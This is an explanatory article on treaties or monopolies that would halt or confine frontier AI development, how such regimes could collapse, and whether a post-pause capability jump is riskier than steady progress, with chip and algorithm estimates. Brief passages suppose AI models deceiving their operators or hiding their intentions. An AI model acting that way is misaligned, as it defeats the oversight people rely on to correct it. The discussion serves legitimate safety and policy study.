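# Capability overhang and breakout risk if a frontier AI consolidation regime collapses

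## What a frontier AI consolidation regime is and how it could collapse

A frontier AI consolidation regime is an arrangement, by law or treaty, that confines the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems to one or a few projects, or halts it. No such regime exists yet. Supporters expect that some future AI system will be so powerful that nobody could correct a serious mistake in building it, so they want few groups, or none, to try before the science is ready. A standing objection is that chips and better methods may keep accumulating while the regime holds. If it then collapsed, many developers could jump ahead at once, perhaps faster than anyone could respond. This stored-up potential is usually called an overhang.

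### What frontier AI development needs

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a vast body of examples. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the finished model.

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, algorithms (the design of the model and the procedure for training it), data for the model to learn from, and skilled staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research. The paper is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for a halt.

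Chips and algorithms can partly substitute for each other, so it helps to combine them in one measure, effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer that doubles its chips in a year when algorithms become three times as efficient ends the year with six times the effective compute. Algorithms can be the larger factor. One benchmark production-planning problem could be solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounts for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000, according to figures from a US presidential advisory council reproduced on LessWrong, a discussion forum.

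Scher and colleagues use an estimate that, for modern AI, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. This makes a regime harder to design. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 operations but allows research to continue. After four years at that rate, a run just under the cap would yield a model that would have needed about 81 times as many operations at the start (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). If the treaty instead stops research but doesn't restrict chips, capability still rises through larger training runs. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

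### Monopoly and moratorium

In a monopoly, one project, or a few under common control, does all the frontier work, and everyone else stays below some limit. The project could be national or shared between countries. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, for example, proposes an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources and builds on an earlier scheme for central control, the Multinational AGI Consortium.

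In a moratorium, nobody does frontier work. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would impose one by prohibiting training runs above 10^24 operations, requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22, and restricting research into better algorithms. Any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Developers had already exceeded the 10^24 limit by then; DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations. The treaty would allow existing models to keep running.

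The treaty has to cover almost every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. This catch-up time is how long a trailing developer needs to match a leader that has stopped. A deal between the United States and China with no enforcement elsewhere might hold for a couple of years before the next country caught up.

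A monopoly keeps making stronger models, so there are always weights worth stealing, while a strict moratorium allows no stronger models to be made. But a moratorium might turn into a monopoly as it ends, since Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their ban.

Supporters of either form want fewer critical attempts and less racing. A critical attempt is the building or deployment of an AI system so powerful that nobody could correct a failure afterwards, and each independent attempt adds to the chance of disaster. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by pressing on whatever the others do, though all might prefer that everyone slowed down. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has indicated he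 joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. A developer with no close rival can spend longer on testing and delay a release that looks unsafe without losing the lead to a less careful developer.

During 2026 the idea moved from specialist papers into politics. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to back an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories, who include senior executives, want the means to slow down if necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The same month the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, whose scenario, Plan A, recommends a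 US–China deal to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In November Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that includes speed limits on AI that improves itself, but called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Of these proposals, only Plan A describes anything close to a consolidation regime. The agreement that company executives signed with President Trump in September focuses mainly on self-regulation, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight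 of AI risks*, 2026).

### Three routes to collapse

The consequences of a collapse depend on how it happens and on what the regime has allowed to accumulate. The hardware overhang is computing power that exists but that nobody is using for the largest training runs or systems it could support. These chips may spend all day serving customers with older models, but they still count because their owner could use them for something much bigger. The software overhang consists of known algorithms and techniques that could raise capability at once but that the regime bans or nobody uses. Together they make up the capability overhang, the gap between the AI that exists and the AI that somebody could quickly build with available hardware and software. Trained weights are a separate matter because they are already a finished system.

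The regime could collapse through **defection**, in which a party to the agreement cheats in secret or walks out. A breakout is the rapid advance past the regime's limits that follows. The defector has its own chips and whatever banned algorithms it knows, which could be all of them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, explains that Plan A lets companies study new algorithms but makes them publish the results, after which a consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A defector could therefore start using all the banned algorithms almost at once. It would have frontier weights only if it had hosted the authorised project or trained a model in secret.

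How much harm this does depends on the response window, the time other parties have to detect a breakout and act before it becomes decisive. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty may leave this window short because it lets existing chips survive. If the parties scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to let the chips survive so that today's AI could stay in use, and they rely on inspection and the will to enforce. Whether that is enough depends partly on whether an intelligence explosion is possible, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Forethought fears that a secret one, run on a large stock of chips, could be over within a week. A government that suspects a rival of preparing one has a reason to go first, so one defection, or even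 a rumour of one, may prompt others. Plan A tries to deter defection through mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement in which each side can destroy or disable the other's data centres if the agreement breaks down.

**Theft or leaks** can release weights or algorithms while the regime is still standing. A thief who steals weights gets a working model, but no chips to run it on. Algorithms are harder to contain than chips because a researcher can carry an idea out in memory, and Forethought expects software progress, unlike hardware progress, to leak to covert projects. A monopoly has the most to lose because its weights are the best in the world. Under a moratorium, the likely loss is research and the weights of older models. A leak need not end the regime, but it weakens the case for staying in, because members would be keeping to limits that the thief ignores. Theft or leaks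 can also accompany defection. Forethought imagines a defector copying its weights and research to safety just before its rivals destroy its data centres.

**Political change or expiry.** A new government repudiates the deal, public support fades, or a fixed term runs out without renewal. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders one day weighing the danger of someone else's covert project against the danger of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. This route releases the most resources to the most people, because every chip owner is free to use their chips, every banned algorithm becomes lawful, and, if a monopoly breaks up, each partner may leave with a copy of the weights. It is also likely to give the most warning, since elections and treaty withdrawals mostly happen in public, unlike cheating and theft.

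A regime can also end as planned rather than collapse. Its agreement can include a relaxation condition, which loosens the limits once the parties have met it. One of the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest is a multi-year track record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

New technology could undermine a regime without any of these events. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would not be robust to a different way of building AI that needs far fewer chips. Such a discovery would not itself end a treaty, but it would make cheating easy and hard to detect, so it would probably undermine the regime through defection.

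### How the meaning of "overhang" changed

"Overhang" originally referred to hardware getting ahead of software, rather than to pauses in AI development. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* entry cites a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". The worry at that time was that if chips became plentiful before anyone worked out how to write a powerful AI, the first such program could be run in many copies immediately. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term this way and concludes that as soon as one powerful system exists, a large number of them probably do. If the software came first, while hardware was still expensive, powerful AI would start out rare.

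Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used the idea in an argument about how quickly an AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom used "recalcitrance" to mean how hard a system is to improve. Recalcitrance might be low for hardware. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes from an online reading group, summarises the point as being that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware.

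Readers objected early on to Bostrom's idea of an overhang. One contribution to *Superintelligence 6* held that the overhangs in hardware and in "content" (the stock of human writing that an AI could absorb quickly) seemed to have been used up already and were one-off events anyway. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argued that anyone with a promising AI would already be running it on nearly as much hardware as they could get, so Bostrom's overhang would require researchers who are content to "leave money on the table".

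In the debate over pauses, "overhang" instead refers to the gap that opens when a law or treaty holds developers back while chips, techniques or both accumulate. The worry is what happens when the restraint ends. Forethought's "dry tinder" is an overhang in this sense. Both meanings are still in use, along with several others. A post filed under the LessWrong entry is titled *Taboo "compute overhang"*, using the forum's word for dropping a term and spelling out what one means.

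There are good grounds for that advice, because people use "overhang" for three different claims, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the others. Some mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. This tells us very little unless we know which algorithms they have in mind, since good enough algorithms would need only a small amount of hardware. Others mean that developers could quickly make the largest training runs much larger, which depends on budgets and chip supply. Still others mean that the first human-level AI would have room to improve its own algorithms on the same chips.

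Confusing them also leads to misapplied arguments. The argument that developers wouldn't pass up available profits is a fair objection to Bostrom's version, where hardware goes unused only because people overlook it or aren't interested. It doesn't apply to an overhang under a regime, because the law requires developers to forgo those profits. This kind of overhang also grows every year that factories keep shipping chips.

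The confusion can also obscure a regime's control over hardware. In the older story, nobody decides how much hardware there will be when the software arrives, but a regime's members can count chips and decide how many to make. Plan A would hold back software and let computing power grow. Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on new chips and chip factories while software advances slowly, which would keep the hardware overhang small but make leaks to covert projects more of a problem.

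## Arguments over whether a sudden jump is worse than steady progress

A stock of unused chips and banned algorithms is not dangerous in itself. Without the regime, developers would have used them already, and the AI they make possible would already exist. The overhang objection therefore needs a further claim, that reaching a given level of capability suddenly is worse than reaching it gradually. In steps, the argument is:

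1. A pause in frontier development ends abruptly.
2. While it lasted, chips, algorithms and money accumulated at something like their usual rate.
3. Developers can quickly turn these into capability, so AI jumps to roughly where it would have been without the pause.
4. The jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over the years of the pause.

People draw two conclusions from this. The weaker one is that a four-year pause gains less than four years' worth of safety. The stronger one is that a pause does more harm than good, which is true only if the danger of the jump outweighs everything gained beforehand. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in August 2023 and published later, criticizes people who raise the objection for often being unclear about which conclusion they mean.

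Critics of the overhang argument reject different steps in it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that restraint need not end in one abrupt release. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* disputes that inputs would pile up at the usual rate and that developers could use them up quickly. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, doubts that developers could fully return to the old trend. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that steady progress would be much safer.

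### The 2023 pause debate

In 2023 OpenAI used the overhang as an argument for speed. *Planning for AGI and beyond* said many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. Short timelines mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities across the board, arrives soon, and takeoff is the passage from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. If AGI came early, less spare computing power would be available to speed up the takeoff. The same reasoning counts against a consolidation regime, because a moratorium on large training runs adds directly to the overhang, as *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out.

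Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023), written for a debate week on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the fullest case against a pause. Belrose argues that developers fix AI systems by noticing bad behaviour, choosing a correction and intervening. When each system is only modestly stronger than the last, they can do this many times, and well-tested older systems can help with the new one. After a jump, they may face a system much smarter than themselves and all the AIs they trust. Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to such fast takeoffs. Yudkowsky, who supports a pause, also thinks most of the danger lies in having to get the first critical attempt right, but they disagree about whether a pause makes that attempt more or less likely to succeed.

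Belrose thinks a pause would make steady progress less likely, because hardware would keep improving under any realistic pause. Graphics chips have many uses besides AI, so governments would find it hard to stop work on them. If performance for the price kept doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, hardware alone would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years, and lifting the pause at once would release the whole gain. Belrose grants that a gradual phase-out would help, but argues that it would not solve the problem, since the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. Belrose also doubts that governments would manage a careful phase-out, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and political pressure would build to lift the pause as soon as possible.

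Much of this objection depends on assuming that the pause is not international and does not cover hardware. It is weaker against a regime that covers almost every country and limits chip production.

There is also a tension within the essay. To show that progress is gradual by default, Belrose points out that capability follows a power law in training compute, so each further gain requires multiplying the compute again. But then a 16-fold backlog would also produce only a limited gain.

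Belrose's historical evidence is out of date. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no system resembling general AI to study, and Belrose thinks their years of theory achieved little and may have misled the field. Belrose argues that a pause would bring back such a period by confining researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. By June 2026, models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A pause that began now would leave researchers with much stronger models to study than they had before 2020 or in 2023.

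In a companion essay that Belrose cites, Matthew Barnett estimates a 10 to 50 per cent chance of an indefinite pause, in which society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. This is partly because everybody can see that the jump grows with each year of the pause, and fear of it may lead governments to keep extending the pause or loosen it only very slowly. A government that demanded proof of safety first might wait decades, because nobody knows how to rule out that an AI is hiding its intentions. Barnett suspects that enforcing the ban for that long, as computing gets cheaper, would require something like a global police state.

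A pause that nobody dares to lift can still end in a sudden jump, because a regime can collapse without anyone deciding to end it. Fear of the jump may stop a parliament from repealing a ban, but it won't stop a defector or a thief. A long regime could therefore lose the option of an orderly end while a disorderly one becomes more dangerous.

### Would capability return to the old trend?

According to Stein-Perlman, the objection that a cap on training leads to rapid progress later holds only if somebody suddenly reverses or evades the cap and progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been.

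Stein-Perlman offers two simplified models of how developers catch up after a pause. In one, an underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the pause and developers return to it afterwards. In the other, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so a four-year pause delays everything by four years and there is no jump. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. One way to judge is to ask how good a model a GPT-4-sized training run would have produced in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, computing power was the main constraint, and a developer with enough chips could catch up fast. If it would have been much worse, the algorithms and experience gained in the intervening years mattered a great deal, and developers coming out of a strict moratorium would still have to acquire their equivalent.

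Progress would probably not recover fully after a pause. Developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one, so a run of 10^28 operations would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. Better models also help developers make further progress by speeding up research, earning revenue, attracting investors and staff, and yielding data on how people use them. A developer under a pause would miss most of these benefits.

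*Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that if nobody is allowed to train larger models, companies have less reason to pay for new chips, factories and research, and fewer people enter the field. Much of the remaining work also has to be done in sequence, so a large part of the backlog may take developers nearly as long after a pause as it would have without one.

Several readers of that essay replied that a cap on the largest training runs would leave most of the demand for chips in place, since companies would keep buying them to run existing models, and that hobbyists would keep finding ways to run those models faster. One commenter multiplied assumed gains in chips, algorithms and budgets, and concluded that the largest run could be 32,000 times bigger after a three-year pause. That figure is hardly a forecast, because it includes a 64-fold gain from chips, where Belrose's doubling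 time would give a little over twofold in three years. But the readers were right that the answer depends on what the regime covers. A cap on training alone leaves chip makers with most of their customers, while a treaty that also restricts research and chip production prevents much of the accumulation.

### What people would miss on the way

If capability jumps back to the old trend, the new systems arrive no earlier than they would have if development had never stopped, and the world has lived with weaker ones until then. This is a strong reply to the objection. The jump could be worse only because of what people would have learned or done during gradual progress.

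AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* points out that a sudden jump would give safety researchers less time with cutting-edge models. Stein-Perlman thinks their time is most valuable near the end, when they can see what a very dangerous system will look like. But the pause also gives them extra years to study existing models. How valuable those years are depends on whether lessons from weaker models hold for stronger ones. The objection also depends on some lessons carrying over, because if nothing learned from safe models applied to dangerous ones, gradual progress would teach researchers nothing useful either.

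A regime can avoid part of this loss. Stein-Perlman notes that developers could train models and share them with safety researchers without releasing them widely. A monopoly could do that for as long as it lasts, but a strict moratorium rules it out.

A sudden jump might also deprive the world of early warnings. On a gradual path, a model that deceives its operators while it is still weak does limited damage, and people can react. Stein-Perlman lists frightening capabilities among the things that could turn companies or governments against building highly capable AI. After a jump, the first clear warning might come from a system that nobody can correct. But a world that has agreed to a pause has presumably taken some warning seriously already, and it can still learn from the failures of the models it runs. Warnings on the gradual path also don't help much if the next model arrives before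 anyone has acted on them.

A sudden jump would also strain institutions, which Amodei compares to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. They would have months to deal with changes that might otherwise have come over several years. But their slowness is also a reason to pause, because a pause gives them time. Carlsmith mentions biological catastrophes and AI-powered authoritarianism among the risks that restraint would leave more time to prepare for. Institutions would still be preparing for systems nobody has used, though, and Stein-Perlman thinks society adapts largely by using AI widely. A pause probably helps most against threats people can already foresee, such as engineered pandemics.

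The replies are weakest on the risk of many developers reaching a dangerous level together. A cap erodes the leader's lead by holding it still while others catch up. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* expects new companies to spend the pause learning what the leaders know and to race them once it ends. Carlsmith describes a strategy of "burning a lead", in which a developer that is well ahead slows down to work on safety. After a collapse, there might be no developer far enough ahead to do this.

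Uninterrupted progress would also take several developers past the danger level, perhaps within months of one another. Even a few months help, though, because the leader can use that time for testing, and rivals who see its system fail may reconsider. The danger of several developers passing that level at once comes mainly from the regime's expiry or repeal, rather than from defection or theft.

### Two worlds that meet in year five

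Stein-Perlman asks how much better it is for two years' worth of AI progress to happen steadily over two years than all at once at the end.

Suppose capability rises in five equal steps, the fifth step makes a critical attempt possible, and two worlds complete that step at the end of year five. The steady world takes a year over each step. The frozen world stays at the starting level for four years, then climbs all five steps in the fifth year, taking about ten weeks over each.

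| By the end of year five | Steady world | Frozen world |
|---|---|---|
| Study of the starting models | Less than a year before stronger ones appear | Four years without distraction |
| Study of each stronger generation | About a year before the next | About ten weeks before the next |
| Safety methods | Tried on each new generation, with time to repair failures | Refined on old models, then tried on new ones in a hurry |
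| Warning incidents | Spread over several years | Few at first, then crowded into months |
| Laws and defences | Based on experience, and often late | Prepared in advance, and based on forecasts |
| Leading developers | Probably some months apart | Possibly level with one another |

On these assumptions, the frozen world has gained no time. Both worlds have had 60 months, but the frozen one spent 48 of them with AI capabilities held at their starting level. If a month while capabilities are advancing is more useful for preparation than a month beforehand, as *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* holds, the frozen world is less well prepared.

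But the example assumes a complete return to the trend within a year. If the climb took two years, the frozen world would complete the fifth step at the end of year six. It would have spent 48 more months at the bottom and 36 fewer months climbing, so it would be better off if a month at the bottom was worth more than three quarters of a month on the climb. With a three-year climb, the figure falls to a half. If developers simply resumed at the old rate, the frozen world would gain four years at the bottom without losing any climbing time.

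It also assumes that people know which step is dangerous, and *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that they don't. If the third step is enough to cause a catastrophe, the steady world reaches it after three years and the frozen world after about four years and seven months. The freeze therefore delays the danger by about nineteen months, even though both worlds complete the fifth step on the same day.

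The essay suggests that an overhang deprives researchers of valuable time only if developers use it up much faster than they would otherwise have crossed the last stretch before superintelligence. Many people who worry about overhangs expect that stretch to last only a couple of years in any case. For their worry to hold, they would have to believe that developers could exhaust the overhang within months, or a year at most, which the essay describes as unlikely.

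The objection is stronger if the dangerous step is AI that can do AI research. A world that had frozen progress would reach that step later but with more chips to run the AI on, so it could then move through the next steps faster than a world that had progressed steadily.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Carlsmith favours serious efforts at restraint, but lists overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm, because built-up progress could hurt a civilisation that hasn't adapted to it. Carlsmith thinks it misleading to picture one pause in which researchers make a great deal of progress before "the dam breaks" and the race resumes as before. A better regime would set safety standards for each new level of capability and let developers proceed when they meet them. It could also adjust the standards if unapproved projects were catching up. Under such a regime, the stored-up chips and algorithms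 need not all come into use on a single day.

Staged approval would be hard to run between rival countries. Reviewers would probably need to see a developer's most sensitive methods to judge whether the next system was safe, and each government would expect its secrets to leak through the reviewers to the other side's covert projects.

Carlsmith also doubts that restraint could last for decades, because covert projects could keep improving their algorithms. By one estimate, the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to match a leader that had stopped, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could still maintain restraint for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years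 for alignment research. If so, a short regime would get most of the benefit while the overhang was still small, and each further year would add to the overhang for less benefit.

Yudkowsky and Soares have little faith in the gradual path. They think intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual from the human point of view, but too fast for other animals to adapt meaningfully. Similarly, an AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand smarter AIs run instead. The chips used to train it would also become free to run copies of it. Keeping every chip busy would therefore not guarantee a gradual takeoff. They add that growing more AIs as early as possible does not help make AIs care about what their designers intend.

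If they are right, the steady world in the example is much less safe than it looks. However, the comparison with animals is loose, because developers can test each model, whereas chimpanzees could not test early humans. Thresholds would also make some collapses worse, because a system that crossed one after a long pause would have more chips available to run on.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the overhang argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares call the argument an excuse when it comes from him. Their complaint about Altman is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

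By 2026, the fear of a sudden jump had also become an argument for restraint. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most signatories of the AI employees' letter want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do, but without a period of extremely fast progress. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt on a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

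Their worry undermines Belrose's baseline, in which progress is gradual if nobody interferes. If automated AI research is likely to bring a jump anyway, the alternative to a regime is an earlier jump, after fewer years of preparation.

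## Estimates of how much computing power and know-how a pause stores up

How far AI would jump after a collapse depends on how much more developers would have to work with than when they stopped. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers, each covering the whole length of the pause:

*stored gain = growth in usable chips × growth in algorithmic efficiency × change in the share of chips that one project can gather*

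Growth in chips and progress in algorithms together determine how much the world's effective compute grows. A single project's effective compute also depends on its share of the world's chips, which could be larger or smaller after a collapse than before.

The result is easier to interpret as years of ordinary progress. If the effective compute behind the largest training runs would have grown 15-fold a year without a pause, a stored gain of 225-fold (15 × 15) equals two years of that growth. In general, the number of years is the logarithm of the stored gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

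At current growth rates, a three-year pause would store up about a 475-fold gain, equal to 2.3 years of progress. If chips and algorithms each improved only 1.5-fold a year, the gain would be about 11-fold, equal to 0.9 years of progress.

### Counting chips

The best figures on chips come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. It estimates sales from company accounts and other disclosures. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. For example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s.

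Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year covered by its *Data Insights*. If that rate continued through a three-year pause, the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 17.6-fold. The chips that existed at the start would then provide only about 6 per cent of the total, so nearly all of the hardware overhang would consist of chips made during the pause.

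The choice of starting year matters more than errors in the count. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT. Three years at that rate would multiply it by 36. An older Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia's chips, shows growth of 2.3-fold a year since 2019, or a factor of 12 over three years. Growth may also have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations.

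Chip counts are fairly good for Nvidia. Epoch estimates that it sold about 790,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 676,000 to 930,000. The counts are much weaker for Huawei, whose sales of one chip in early 2024 could have been anywhere from 6,250 to 25,000. Epoch warns readers not to take these ranges too literally. This uncertainty makes it harder to estimate what China could do after leaving an agreement.

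Peak operations per second are also a poor guide to how many AI agents a chip can run, because that depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. On a measure that includes these, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year. One year of data doesn't establish a trend, but if chips keep improving at this rate, a defector could run many more copies of a powerful model it had trained than we would estimate from the 17.6-fold figure.

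### Measuring better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress indirectly, by comparing how much computing power models from different years needed to reach the same level of performance. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed halved about every eight months, a gain of a little under threefold each year. Their 95 per cent range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

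That estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It ends before the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and it assumes an improvement is equally valuable at every size of training run. Gundlach and colleagues questioned that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho and colleagues' results imply a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but small-scale experiments and published results could account for less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over the older design grows with the size of the run.

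Researchers confined to small runs during a pause couldn't test which ideas work at large scale, so they would probably make slower progress. But they might also underrate some of their ideas, and the first developer to test those ideas at scale after a collapse could gain more than expected.

A newer experiment suggests slower progress at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. If these gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The largest run used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than a run of 10^26, and the models were tested on fairly easy questions, so progress at the frontier may well be different.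 If data is the larger source of gains, a research ban that covers only model designs and training methods would miss most of them.

None of this evidence covers the developments of 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has now gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times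 as fast.

Putting this number straight into the calculation would give an implausible result. Loss depends on computing power, data and algorithms together. If effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year before 2026, and each tenfold increase lowered the loss by the same amount, a slope seven times as steep would mean growth of 15^7, or about 170 million-fold, a year. A better explanation is that the earlier slope was unusually shallow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training.

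The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces, and that the company admits its test set is small. Broader capability indices don't show the same break. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have suggested a possible explanation for the mismatch, which is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. But Anthropic has seen rapid gains too. It published its own loss curve in December, and the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a sharp drop in loss for an unreleased November model and a clear rise in its general capability score.

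Threefold a year is still a reasonable assumption for the frontier, but it may now be too low, because AI does a growing share of the research. Epoch estimates that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled roughly every month. If a pause left existing models running and did not restrict research, these agents could look for better algorithms during the pause.

### How many chips one project could gather

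OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Epoch describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual work.

A project's share of computing power can change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had only about a million at the end of 2025. Governments could move more chips than that by seizing them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. An American project that took every chip in the country would have nearly six times OpenAI's share, while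 a Chinese project that did the same would have roughly the same share as OpenAI.

The share can also fall. If a monopoly broke up and its partners divided the data centres, each would have fewer chips than the joint project had, even though the total was unchanged.

A project could also devote more of its chips to a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of four to six. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. But data on the leading companies has been thin since early 2025. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train.

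A training run of 10^26 operations is very small compared with what the available chips could do. A million H100-equivalents, each carrying out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (about 40 per cent of an H100's peak for 16-bit arithmetic), would finish it in under three days. In 100 days they could complete a run 35 times as large. So there is a considerable hardware overhang before any pause begins. A company can't easily use it, because it would have to cut off its customers and stop its other experiments, but a government that had decided to break out might accept both.

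### Three years under different rules

Without a pause, training compute would grow fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for combined growth of 15-fold a year. The table compares several kinds of regime with that rate, assuming each project's share of the chips stays the same. "Weak research ban" means algorithms still improve 1.5-fold a year through leaks, covert work and research the ban doesn't cover. "Flat" sales mean factories keep shipping chips at their late-2025 rate.

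| Regime, after three years | Chips | Algorithms | Stored gain | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs, chip sales keep growing | 17.6× | 27× | 475× | 2.3 |
| Cap on training runs, chip sales flat | 3.4× | 27× | 92× | 1.7 |
| Cap and weak research ban, chip sales keep growing | 17.6× | 3.4× | 59× | 1.5 |
| Cap and no new chips, research continues | 1× | 27× | 27× | 1.2 |
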